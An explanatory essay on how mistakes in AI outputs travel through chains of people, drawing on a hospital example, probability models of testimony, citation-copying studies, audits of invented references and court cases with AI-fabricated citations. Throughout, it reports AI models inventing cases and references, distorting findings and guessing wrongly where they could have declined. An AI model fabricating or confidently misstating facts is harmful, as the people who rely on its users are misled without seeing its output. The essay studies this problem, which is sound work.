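# Second- and third-order effects of relying on AI: how errors spread through chains of people

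## What counts as a second- or third-order effect

People who never use a chatbot can still depend on what one produced. A patient may take a drug on the advice of a doctor who asked an AI system about it, or a judge may read a brief that a lawyer drafted with one. If the AI system makes a mistake, it reaches the doctor or lawyer first and can then reach the patient or judge. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the 272 experts on AI risk who were surveyed judged the general public and AI users the most vulnerable to AI risks, and put false information among the five most severe risks.

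The order of an effect depends on how many people stand between the AI and the person affected. A first-order effect falls on the person who uses an AI output directly. A second-order effect falls on someone who relies on that person and did not consult the AI. A third-order effect falls on someone with two or more people between them and the AI. A dependence chain is a series of people who each take a claim or decision from the person before them. Each step from one person to the next is a link.

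### A trial, a memo and a protocol

An imaginary example shows how to count the orders of effect. A clinical trial finds a drug safe for outpatients aged 65 to 75. A hospital pharmacist asks an AI system to summarise the trial, and the system drops the age limit, describing the drug as safe for "older outpatients". The pharmacist repeats this in a memo. The committee that sets the hospital's prescribing rules reads the memo and writes the finding into a protocol. Months later, a nurse in the outpatient clinic follows the protocol and gives the drug to a patient aged 90.

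| Who | Relies on | People between them and the AI | Order of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | the AI summary | none | first |
| Committee | the pharmacist's memo | one | second |
| Nurse | the committee's protocol | two | third |
| Patient | the nurse | three | third |

The committee has several members but counts as one step, because they took the claim together from a single memo. The nurse and the patient count as the same order, although the patient is one link further away. They are in a different order from the committee because they would find it harder to learn about the AI. A committee member can find out by asking the pharmacist one question, where the sentence came from, but if the nurse asks the committee, she learns only that it came from a memo.

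The mistake also does no harm at most steps in the chain. It doesn't hurt the pharmacist or the committee, and a 70-year-old who gets the drug under the same protocol is in the group that the trial covered. The protocol might work well for months before the first 90-year-old patient arrives.

"Second-order effect" also commonly means a consequence of a consequence. If the hospital's pharmacists got used to AI summaries and stopped reading trial reports, then after a few years fewer of them would notice a missing age limit. This is better described as a feedback effect, meaning a change in checking, skills, records or training data that alters how many errors arise or get through later. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loop, in which people who leave their thinking to AI systems risk losing the skill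 and motivation to solve problems alone, and with them the ability to judge how far to trust the system. Another loop occurs when developers train new models on text that people wrote with older ones. Feedback effects can occur at any order. A pharmacist who loses the habit of reading trials is a first-order user experiencing a feedback effect, while the 90-year-old patient, at third order, may have been affected only by a single error passed along the chain.

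Existing lists of AI risks tend to use different categories. Ibrahim and colleagues sort risks into individual and societal, and into near-term and long-term. Their near-term individual risks include both a person misdiagnosing themselves using an AI system and a professional misdiagnosing someone else using one. Counting the people an error passes through separates these cases, because the person who misdiagnosed themselves saw the AI's answer and could have doubted it, while the professional's patient saw only the professional.

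### Why people rely on reasons they cannot check

The committee, the nurse and the patient all behaved normally. Philosophers call their position epistemic dependence, the subject of Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). *Trust in Science*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, gives a working definition. One person depends epistemically on another when, for example, the other has the relevant evidence, and relying on them is more rational than relying on oneself or spending a lot of time and effort getting and fully understanding the evidence.

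Almassi recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that Hardwig noticed he believed many things for which he had no evidence. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but one person has too little time and intellect to do it for all. Similarly, a nurse who insisted on reading the trials behind every line of every protocol would treat very few patients, and would probably judge the trials less well than the committee does. She does better to rely on the committee, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

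Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason a layperson has to believe an expert. Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind but can still give them knowledge. Critics replied that blind trust is hard to justify at all. Much recent work avoids this problem with a broader view of evidence, in which a reliable person's word is itself a reason to believe what they say.

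The broader view seems right, and it shows where AI causes trouble. The committee does have evidence in the pharmacist's word, her training and her past memos, but all of it is about the pharmacist. It supports the memo's claim only if the claim came from the kind of work that earned her good record, and a sentence copied from an AI summary doesn't meet that condition.

### Automation bias and fabrication

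The pharmacist's position is different because she depends on a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, including one's own knowledge, and to search less hard for anything that contradicts it. Ibrahim and colleagues list it among the mechanisms behind overreliance, which they define as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong outputs or by handing over decisions it should not make. They distinguish overreliance, which is an act, from trust, which is a state of mind. A pharmacist in a hurry can therefore copy a summary she does not particularly trust. Language models make the copying easier because they produce wrong statements as fluently and confidently as right ones.

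Automation bias can explain why the pharmacist accepted the summary, but not why the committee accepted the memo, because the committee never dealt with a machine. Its members accepted the memo out of ordinary trust in a colleague. So a warning on the chatbot's screen reaches only the pharmacist unless she passes it on.

The best-known errors of language models are fabrications, often called hallucinations, which are outputs that refer to something that does not exist. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers were first-order users, and the judge and the lawyers' client were affected at second order.

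The missing age limit is a different kind of error, a distortion, in which someone changes the meaning of a real finding while restating it. Distortions are much harder than fabrications for people further along the chain to catch. A court clerk can expose an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing. Anyone who searches for the pharmacist's trial will find a real trial, and will see the problem only after opening the report and checking who took part.

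### Hard cases

Suppose that pharmacists at two hospitals ask the same AI system the same question and both receive the summary without the age limit. Both are first-order users. Neither relied on the other, so no chain connects them, but they have made correlated errors, which are mistakes that several people or systems tend to make on the same cases. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that organisations in health care and other critical sectors may buy the same AI systems, and that shared weaknesses can then amplify failures. The two pharmacists' mistakes become part of the same chain only if someone relies on both, such as an official who treats their two memos as independent opinions. A committee member who checks the memo by asking the same AI system becomes a first-order user herself, and may well get the same mistake.

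If the pharmacist opens the trial report, compares it with the summary and restores the age limit, her memo rests on her own reading. One test is whether a different AI answer would have led to a different memo. If it would not, the AI is no longer part of the chain, and the committee depends on the pharmacist alone. Passing this test may take more checking than it seems. A pharmacist who confirms only that the trial exists has ruled out a fabrication but left the distortion in place. Even a careful reading of the report will not reveal a second trial, with worse results, that the AI system left out.

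The definitions do not require a mistake either. If the AI system had kept the age limit, the committee would have depended on it in the same way, and the benefit to the 90-year-old patient would still have been a third-order effect. Overreliance is narrower, because it requires a wrong output or an unwise delegation. Counting the good cases also has a practical purpose, because nobody can work out how often chains carry errors without counting the chains that carried none.

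The nurse is at third order even though she does not know that AI played a part, because a reader's order depends on the route the claim took, not on what the reader believes about it. If she knew that the sentence began as an AI summary, she might look up the trial. To know that, she would need the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who or what changed it, but the committee kept no such record.

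Two related problems fall outside these definitions. One is deliberate disinformation. A person who invents a trial to sell a drug knows the claim is false, so the task is to find the liar. In the hospital, everyone acted in good faith, so questioning them about their motives would reveal nothing.

The other is error that passes between AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, analyses failures that arise when two or more agents interact, and mostly sets aside dealings between agents and humans. Dependence chains consist of people, so a string of agents counts as one AI system however long it is. If five agents handle the trial summary before the pharmacist reads it, she is still the first person to use the output and the committee is still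 at second order. The agents may well have made the summary worse, which would raise the rate of first-order error.

### How often the first step goes wrong

First-order error rates differ widely between the leading models of late 2026. A good recent comparison is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business, and each has one short, exact answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The model answers from memory, without documents or a search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

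Another AI model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and admitting uncertainty counts as not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing its scores with those from the original version, which had 6,000.

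The figure that attracts most attention is the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, when it could have hedged or declined. It does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. The word also covers more than fabrication here, since a wrong date for a real event counts.

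Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October, gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so newer models do not always guess less. OpenAI had made a large improvement shortly before, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

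The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is more informative for people further along a chain. Readers can estimate it roughly from the hallucination rate and the net score that the firm also publishes, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong.

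| Model (effort setting) | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives the largest number of correct answers but also about six times as many wrong ones as Gemini 4 Argon, which hedges or declines on about half the questions. A user may well prefer Fable, but people who depend on the user have some reason to prefer Argon, because a wrong answer goes into the user's memo looking like a right one, while a refusal gives the user nothing to include.

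These numbers are useful for comparing models, but they don't reliably predict how often a real memo is wrong. The questions are hard by design, and people at work can often let the model search or give it the document in question. The pharmacist asked for a summary of a particular trial, and a test of recall is weak evidence of whether a model will keep an age limit stated in the text it was given. The rate also depends on the effort setting, which limits how much computing the model does before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort instead of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis. The pharmacist could look all of this up for the model she used, but the committee can't, because it doesn't know that she used one.

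## When an error grows or shrinks along a chain

As people restate the claim in the pharmacist's memo, its accuracy, its reach and people's confidence in it can each rise or fall. These three are easy to confuse because they often change together, but they don't have to. Suppose the committee shortens "older outpatients" to "older patients" in its protocol, and forty nurses read the protocol. The claim is now less accurate, because it also covers inpatients. More people believe it, and they probably trust an official protocol more than they would have trusted a colleague's memo.

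### How accuracy falls

The simplest case is a claim that is either true or false. Suppose it starts out correct, and at each link the person passes it on correctly with probability p and otherwise reverses it. After n links, the probability that it is still correct is

(1 + (2p − 1)^n) ÷ 2

To see why, let y be the probability that the claim is correct before a link. It is correct afterwards if it was right and the person repeated it faithfully (probability p × y), or if it was wrong and the person's mistake corrected it (probability (1 − p) × (1 − y)). Adding these probabilities shows that each link multiplies the distance between the claim's accuracy and one half by 2p − 1. Laplace, in *On the Probability of Testimonies* (1820), derived a more general version, in which each witness has a different reliability and the claim can have any number of possible values.

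The hospital chain has three links, from pharmacist to committee, committee to nurse, and nurse to patient. If each person is 95% reliable, then 2p − 1 is 0.9 and its cube is 0.729, so the patient receives the correct claim about 86% of the time, assuming the pharmacist's version was right. If the AI summary she copied had only a 90% chance of being right, the figure would be about 79%.

Allowing a second mistake to cancel the first is generous. It makes sense for yes-or-no claims, but a dose or a date has many wrong values, and two mistakes in a row will rarely lead back to the right one. With endless alternatives, Laplace's formula becomes a plain product, p^n. The missing age limit is closer to this case, since nobody who reads the memo is likely to write "65 to 75" back in by accident. The choice hardly matters in short chains, but it matters a lot in long ones:

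| Links, each 95% reliable | Correct if mistakes can cancel | Correct if they never cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 36% |

Laplace considered a report passed along a chain of twenty witnesses, each 90% reliable. The probability that what the last one says is true is below one in eight. He compared the loss to light fading as it passes through several panes of glass. As the chain grows without limit, a listener at its end becomes no better informed than someone who heard nothing.

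The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, sets a more general limit. If a person knows about a source only through an intermediary, that person's version cannot contain more information about the source than the intermediary's did. Someone who has only the memo cannot recover an age limit it left out, however skilfully they rewrite or summarise it.

A later link in the chain can be more accurate than an earlier one if it draws on information from outside the chain. If a committee member opens the trial report, she gets information that didn't come through the memo, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. The same is true if she remembers that such trials rarely include people over 80, or if a nurse notices that her oldest patients are doing badly. But a check that tends to miss the same things as the memo will help less than it seems to.

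### When Locke's rule holds

The philosopher John Locke made a similar argument in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690). He observed that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as good proof but refused a copy of a copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. He generalized from this that testimony weakens with each step away from the original. He also held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", which is close to the data processing inequality.

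Locke stated the rule because he saw people doing the opposite. They treated thousand-year-old claims as certain only because several people had repeated them one after another, even though the claims would have seemed doubtful when they were first made.

People can make this mistake by treating a chain as a group of separate witnesses. Suppose two people bring the same yes-or-no claim through separate chains, each 86% accurate. The claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand. Under Laplace's formula for combining chains, it is now about 98% likely to be true. If both people heard it from the same person at the end of one chain, it is only 86% likely. Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements* (1837) draws the same contrast. A very long chain of witnesses leaves an event about as probable as it was without them, while a large number of direct witnesses makes it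 almost certain, provided each is more likely than not to be honest.

David Hume saw a difficulty for Locke's rule. Ancient history has reached modern readers through a very long chain of copies, so if belief weakened at every link, people should eventually stop believing that Julius Caesar existed. In *Of unphilosophical probability*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739), Hume accepted that the evidence would wear away if each link were merely probable. But he thought printed books were different, because the links are all of one kind and depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so a reader who has accepted one link accepts the rest without weighing each.

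Hume was right about Caesar, but he explained why the belief survives without justifying it. Twenty links that are each 90% reliable damage a claim just as much when they are identical as when they differ. Careful copying works because p is so close to 1. At 99.99% reliability per copy, a true-or-false claim is still 99% likely to be right after a hundred copies, while at 95% it is no better than a coin toss. If the mind passes easily over links that look alike, as Hume says, it will also pass over bad ones, so confidence can stay high while accuracy falls.

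These calculations are only as accurate as the value of p. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* mentions the mathematician John Craig, who calculated that the evidence for Christianity would stop being probable 1,454 years after he wrote. Laplace considered the analysis faulty but agreed that printing could only slow the decay of historical evidence.

Locke's rule holds, then, when people pass a claim on imperfectly and nobody brings in new evidence. Copying and pasting nearly breaks the first condition, since a forwarded memo arrives with every word intact, including its mistakes. For text that people forward unchanged, it is more useful to know how many people will receive a mistake before someone catches it.

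### How far an error spreads

Suppose that everyone who holds a mistaken claim passes it to m people, and that each recipient catches the mistake with probability d and drops the claim. On average, m(1 − d) recipients miss it and become new holders, and each of them passes it to m more. Starting from one person, the expected number of new holders at link n is

(m(1 − d))^n

If each person who holds a mistake tells four others, and each of them has a 60% chance of catching it, an average of 1.6 people will miss it at the first link, about 2.6 at the second and about 4.1 at the third. If the chance of catching it is 80%, the averages are 0.8, about 0.6 and about 0.5, so the error is dying out.

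If each person tells m others and catches a share d of errors, an error grows along the chain when m(1 − d) is more than 1 and shrinks when it is less. The threshold is therefore d = 1 − 1/m. For an error to shrink, people who each tell two others need to catch more than 50% of errors. Those who tell four need to catch more than 75%, those who tell ten more than 90%, and those who tell a hundred more than 99%. Checking that works well between colleagues can therefore fail on a mailing list.

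These are averages, and single errors vary a great deal. At a catch rate of 80%, all four of the first recipients catch the mistake 41% of the time, and it goes no further. On average, five people ever hold the mistake, including the first, but a few mistakes will reach dozens. At a catch rate of 60%, which is below the threshold, about 23% of errors still die out.

The formula rests on several assumptions that real organisations often break:

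| Assumption | What changes if it fails |
|---|---|
| Everyone tells the same number of people | Spread depends heavily on whether the error reaches someone with a large audience, such as the protocol committee |
| Every recipient is new | Growth slows as the error runs out of people who have not heard it |
| The catch rate is the same at every link | If it falls from 80% to 70% and then 60%, the third link brings about 1.5 new holders instead of 0.5 |
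| People who catch the error drop it silently | If they warn others, earlier holders may drop it too |
| People catch errors independently | If readers tend to miss the same errors, a few errors spread much further than the average suggests |

The accuracy formula rests on two weak assumptions: that each person relies only on the one before, and that each is equally likely to turn a true claim false or a false one true. If people tend to drop a claim's qualifications and seldom restore them, claims will drift towards the unqualified version rather than towards a 50% chance of being true.

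The most misleading assumption is probably that all errors are equally easy to catch. Suppose that half of the errors entering an organisation are fabrications, which each reader catches 95% of the time, and half are distortions, which each reader catches 65% of the time. The average catch rate is 80%, so if each holder has four recipients, the formula predicts that errors will die out, but only the fabrications do. A distortion will have an average of 2.7 new holders at the third link, and that number will keep growing. A manager who looked only at the average would conclude that the checking was good enough.

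Real catch rates are also hard to find. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found that one 2025 conference had accepted more than 100 papers with invented references, but calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many such papers reviewers stopped.

### What copied misprints reveal

Mistakes in reference lists offer one way to estimate how often people check their sources. A wrong page number does little harm, but it makes copying traceable, because anyone who copies the reference copies the mistake too. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), M. V. Simkin and V. P. Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used such mistakes to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite.

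Simkin and Roychowdhury examined the citations of a famous 1973 physics paper, which had been cited about 4,300 times in a large database. Of these citations, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two people will seldom make the same slip independently, so they concluded that most of the repeats were copied from other papers' reference lists.

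If one person introduced each of the 45 misprints, the other 151 citers copied. Giving the 45 the benefit of the doubt means that 45 out of 196, or 23%, took the reference from the original. To extend this to the citers who made no mistake, Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that people copy wrong references as readily as right ones. In their model, each new citer finds the paper in someone else's reference list. The citer then goes to the original with probability R or copies the reference with probability 1 − R, and in either case may add a new misprint. The model gives

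R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D)

where D is the number of distinct misprints, T the total number of misprints and N the number of citations. The result is 22%. It falls to 17% after a correction for the model's starting point, a single correct citation, and the published estimate was about 20%. A "reader" here is anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source when compiling the list, so even the 20% may not have read the paper closely.

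In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the exercise with twelve papers. The estimates ranged from 10% to 49%. The pooled estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that the true figure was below 34%, and they concluded that scientists copy about 70–90% of citations.

Critics mostly disputed the inference that someone who copies a citation hasn't read the paper. *Sloppy Science*, a post on Princeton University's CITP blog, pointed out that a scientist can read a paper one day and look up its page numbers elsewhere on another. Eugene Garfield, who founded the company behind the database, agreed that people use other papers' reference lists to find references to work they have already read. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that someone with the original at hand has little reason to copy from an unreliable list, and would probably notice the misprint.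 But they conceded in *An introduction to the theory of citing* that their inference "can not be rigorously proved". The US Office of Research Integrity's newsletter (2003) reported that a physicist who had studied citations put the share of citing scientists who read the papers they cite at 50%.

Other objections concern the misprints themselves. The first report mistakenly put the chance of repeating a misprint by accident at 1 in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, although there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. The later study used a more reasonable figure of 1 in 50, but even at that rate, accidents would produce only about 4 instances of the most common misprint instead of 78. Some repeats came from papers that shared an author, and allowing for these raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%.

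The database is a more serious problem. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of its misprinted citations against the citing papers, 16 were correct in print. They treated this as tolerable noise, but a database can also repeat one mistake many times. An article in The Scientist on citation errors describes a wrong page number that went from appearing fewer than five times a year to about 600, and attributes the increase to something other than the authors.

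These objections weaken the claim that 80% of citers never read the paper more than they weaken the evidence that copying references is widespread. Whether citers read the paper matters much more for a distorted finding than for a wrong page number. A scientist who read the paper last year and copied the reference today would still pass on the misprint, but might well recognise a distorted finding.

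Older studies that Simkin and Roychowdhury cite suggest that distorted wording spreads in the same way. Hoerman and Nowicke examined seven papers that reproduced a quotation from the philosopher Ortega and also cited an earlier article that had misquoted it in three places. Six repeated all three changes, which had altered the meaning. That sample is very small, and Broadus found a lower rate in a larger one, where 34 of 148 papers repeated a well-known book's mistake in the title of a work they cited.

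If citers go to the original about 20% of the time and always correct the misprint when they do, then by the reach formula a misprint will spread if each paper containing it supplies the reference to more than 1.25 later papers on average. At the physicist's figure of 50%, the threshold is two.

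## Recorded cases in science, courts and government

Invented references are about as easy to trace as copied misprints. If the same invented court case appears in a lawyer's brief and then in a judge's order, the judge almost certainly took it from the brief, unless both used similar AI systems.

An error passes a link each time the next person accepts it. An invented case in a lawyer's brief passes no links if the judge spots it, and one if the judge puts it into an order. Most recorded errors passed at most one link, and the most in any well-documented case is two. Either errors usually stop early, or people seldom trace the ones that spread further.

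### Invented references in scientific papers

Reference lists provide the largest body of evidence. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They checked only whether a work with each cited title exists.

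Software first looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. Zhao and colleagues searched for the rest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work.

Some real works fail all these steps because they are obscure or because the software garbled their titles. This happened at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. If, for example, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the method would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were invented, without identifying which ones.

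| Collection | Papers audited | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for the whole of 2025 is 146,932 invented references. The data stop in August, so the last four months are extrapolated. PubMed Central contributes more than half of the August total, and its number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

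The evidence that AI caused the rise is circumstantial but fairly strong. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, well after scientists started using chatbots to polish their prose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which supply citations automatically, may explain the delay.

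The increase is spread across many papers, not concentrated in a few junk papers full of invented sources. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Errors are harder to catch when each paper has only a few. If one reference in forty is invented, a reader who checks three at random will miss it more than 90% of the time.

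Authors who cited invented work tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last-named authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Larger teams cited invented work at lower rates, perhaps because more people read the draft. When Zhao and colleagues could match an author listed on an invented paper to a real scientist, that scientist had on average 58% more citations than authors listed on comparable real references. Recognising the name gives readers another reason not to look the paper up.

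Zhao and colleagues also measured how many invented references got past arXiv's moderators, the first people who might have stopped them. The 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation. Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the others by rejecting papers that were poor in other ways.

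Journals did little better. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that authors, reviewers and editors had left 85.3% of the invented references in place. The comparison probably makes journals look more lenient than they are, because some unmatched references may be real works that nobody had reason to remove. It also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, some of which may have had invented references too.

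These figures show errors passing one link in the chain, from an author to a moderator or a journal. They don't show that a later scientist believed an invented paper was real. If later authors caught invented references no more often than arXiv's moderation does, an invented reference would keep spreading only if roughly 1.3 further papers copied it from each paper that contained it, about the same threshold as for copied misprints. Most entries in most reference lists probably attract far fewer copiers than that, so most invented references should die out, though one in a widely read review article could spread much further.

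Google Scholar can make an invented reference look more credible. It lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so once a published paper cites an invented article, that article may get its own entry. An author who searches for the title to check it will then find the entry, but this isn't an independent check, because the entry came from the same kind of reference list that the author was trying to verify. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of entries with citations but no real publication behind them has risen steeply since 2024 among the references in all four collections.

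To avoid accusing authors of inventing real but obscure works, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title. An invented reference would pass this test if enough authors had copied it, so the audit is least able to detect the invented references that have been copied most. Its total is probably too low for this reason, among others.

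It also covers only invented titles. It leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect. And it reflects the AI systems authors used up to 2025. Newer systems that search before answering may invent fewer references, although the rate was still rising at the end of the data, after such systems had come into wide use.

### The invented disease

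Following one fabrication from person to person is much harder. The clearest scientific example is bixonimania, a disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up in early 2024 to test whether AI systems would recognise it as fake. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. They left broad hints, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser", but chatbots still began to describe the disease as real.

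Three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the preprints as genuine sources in a paper for *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, the paper was retracted after the hoax came to light. The error had spread one step, from the researchers to the journal's reviewers and editors.

AI may not have been involved in that link. If the researchers learned of the disease from a chatbot, they were first-order users and the journal was affected at second order. If they found the preprints through an ordinary search, they made the much older mistake of citing papers without reading them closely, since any careful reader would have become suspicious of these two. The hoax shows that invented findings can reach a peer-reviewed journal, but one case can't show how often this happens.

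### Filings that courts caught

Courts have produced the longest list of individual cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court cases around the world that involve material invented by AI. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the database's count at 1,545 by 4 June 2026.

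A smaller British collection gives a better idea of who makes these errors. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, reviews his own list. He recalls that he knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and by late October 2026 he had 100 entries. People without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, account for 64% of them, and lawyers or law-firm teams for 18%. The rest are mixed or unclear. Lee warns that the list includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

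The opposing lawyer or the judge catches most such errors, so the false belief doesn't spread beyond the side that filed them. Each side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to look up the other's cases, and finding that one doesn't exist takes a few minutes.

Invented cases can have second-order effects even when nobody except their first user believes them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals quotes an earlier court's list of the harms (Watkins, 2025). The other side spends time and money exposing the invention, the court loses time it needed for other work, and the client may miss out on arguments that real cases would have supported.

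### Orders that relied on invented cases

In the *Shahid* case itself, the error spread one step further. A man in Georgia had obtained a divorce after giving his wife notice by publication, a method for people whose address is unknown. His wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

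Judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to prepare orders for them (Reason, 2025). This order appeared to come from the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two invented cases in an earlier filing. When the wife appealed and pointed out the invented cases, the lawyer did not address them and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The lawyer used one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

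In June 2025 the Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the matter back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allows. It did not determine who or what had put the invented cases into the order, and could only infer that AI was involved. If it was, the lawyer was the first-order user, the judge was at second order, and the wife, who had lost her case, was at third order.

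She nearly lost the appeal because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. When a transcript is missing, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two invented cases overcame that presumption. An order citing real cases that didn't support it would probably have been much harder to challenge.

A second Georgia case is better documented because the lawyer admitted using AI. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for murder. A prosecutor used AI software to draft both the state's briefs opposing her request for a new trial and the order rejecting the request, without checking the citations. The trial court issued the order on 12 September 2025. Land (2026) wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. The State* that nine of the order's citations either did not exist or did not support the point at issue. The prosecutor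 later identified twelve more bad citations in her trial-court briefs and withdrew nine from her brief to the Supreme Court.

The prosecutor did not volunteer any of this. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the chief justice, Nels Peterson, confronted her about the false citations at a March 2026 hearing. She replied that she did not believe they had been in her version of the order, which someone had since revised. The court pointed out that the same cases were in her briefs, and nine days later she acknowledged in a sworn statement where they had come from.

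In May the Supreme Court cancelled the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side. It suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. It also advised trial judges to review proposed orders keeping in mind that lawyers may have used AI to write them.

In each case, the error passed along one link, from a lawyer to a judge, and then affected someone who had no say in how the order was written. Payne's order stood for almost eight months, and her appeal had to wait while the court investigated the citations. But neither appeal court decided whether the original ruling was wrong. A judge who has already decided and asks a lawyer to write down the reasons might well have ruled the same way with real cases. The invented cases got into binding orders, but there is no proof that they changed who won.

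### An opinion that other lawyers cited

The longest chain started in the office of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey. In the summer of 2025, a law student interning there used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by shareholders against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. Neals (2025) later wrote to the courts' administrative office that the intern had told nobody and had broken the judge's rules. The draft did not go through the usual rounds of review, which include a software check of citations, and the court published it by mistake on 30 June.

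The opinion contained few of the obvious signs of fabrication. Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) found invented quotations from real cases, and two statements attributed to CorMedix that the company was not alleged to have made, but no invented cases. A letter from the company's lawyer, quoted in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, also listed three earlier cases in which the judge had granted a motion to dismiss but the opinion claimed the opposite. All three cases exist, so a clerk who only searched for their names would not have found the errors.

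The letter arrived on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion. By then, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it as persuasive authority. If their lawyers had not consulted the AI themselves, they were at third order, with the intern and the judge's office between them and ChatGPT. The error had passed two links in about three weeks. It would have passed a third if the judge in the Outlook case had relied on the opinion, but no ruling is known to have done so.

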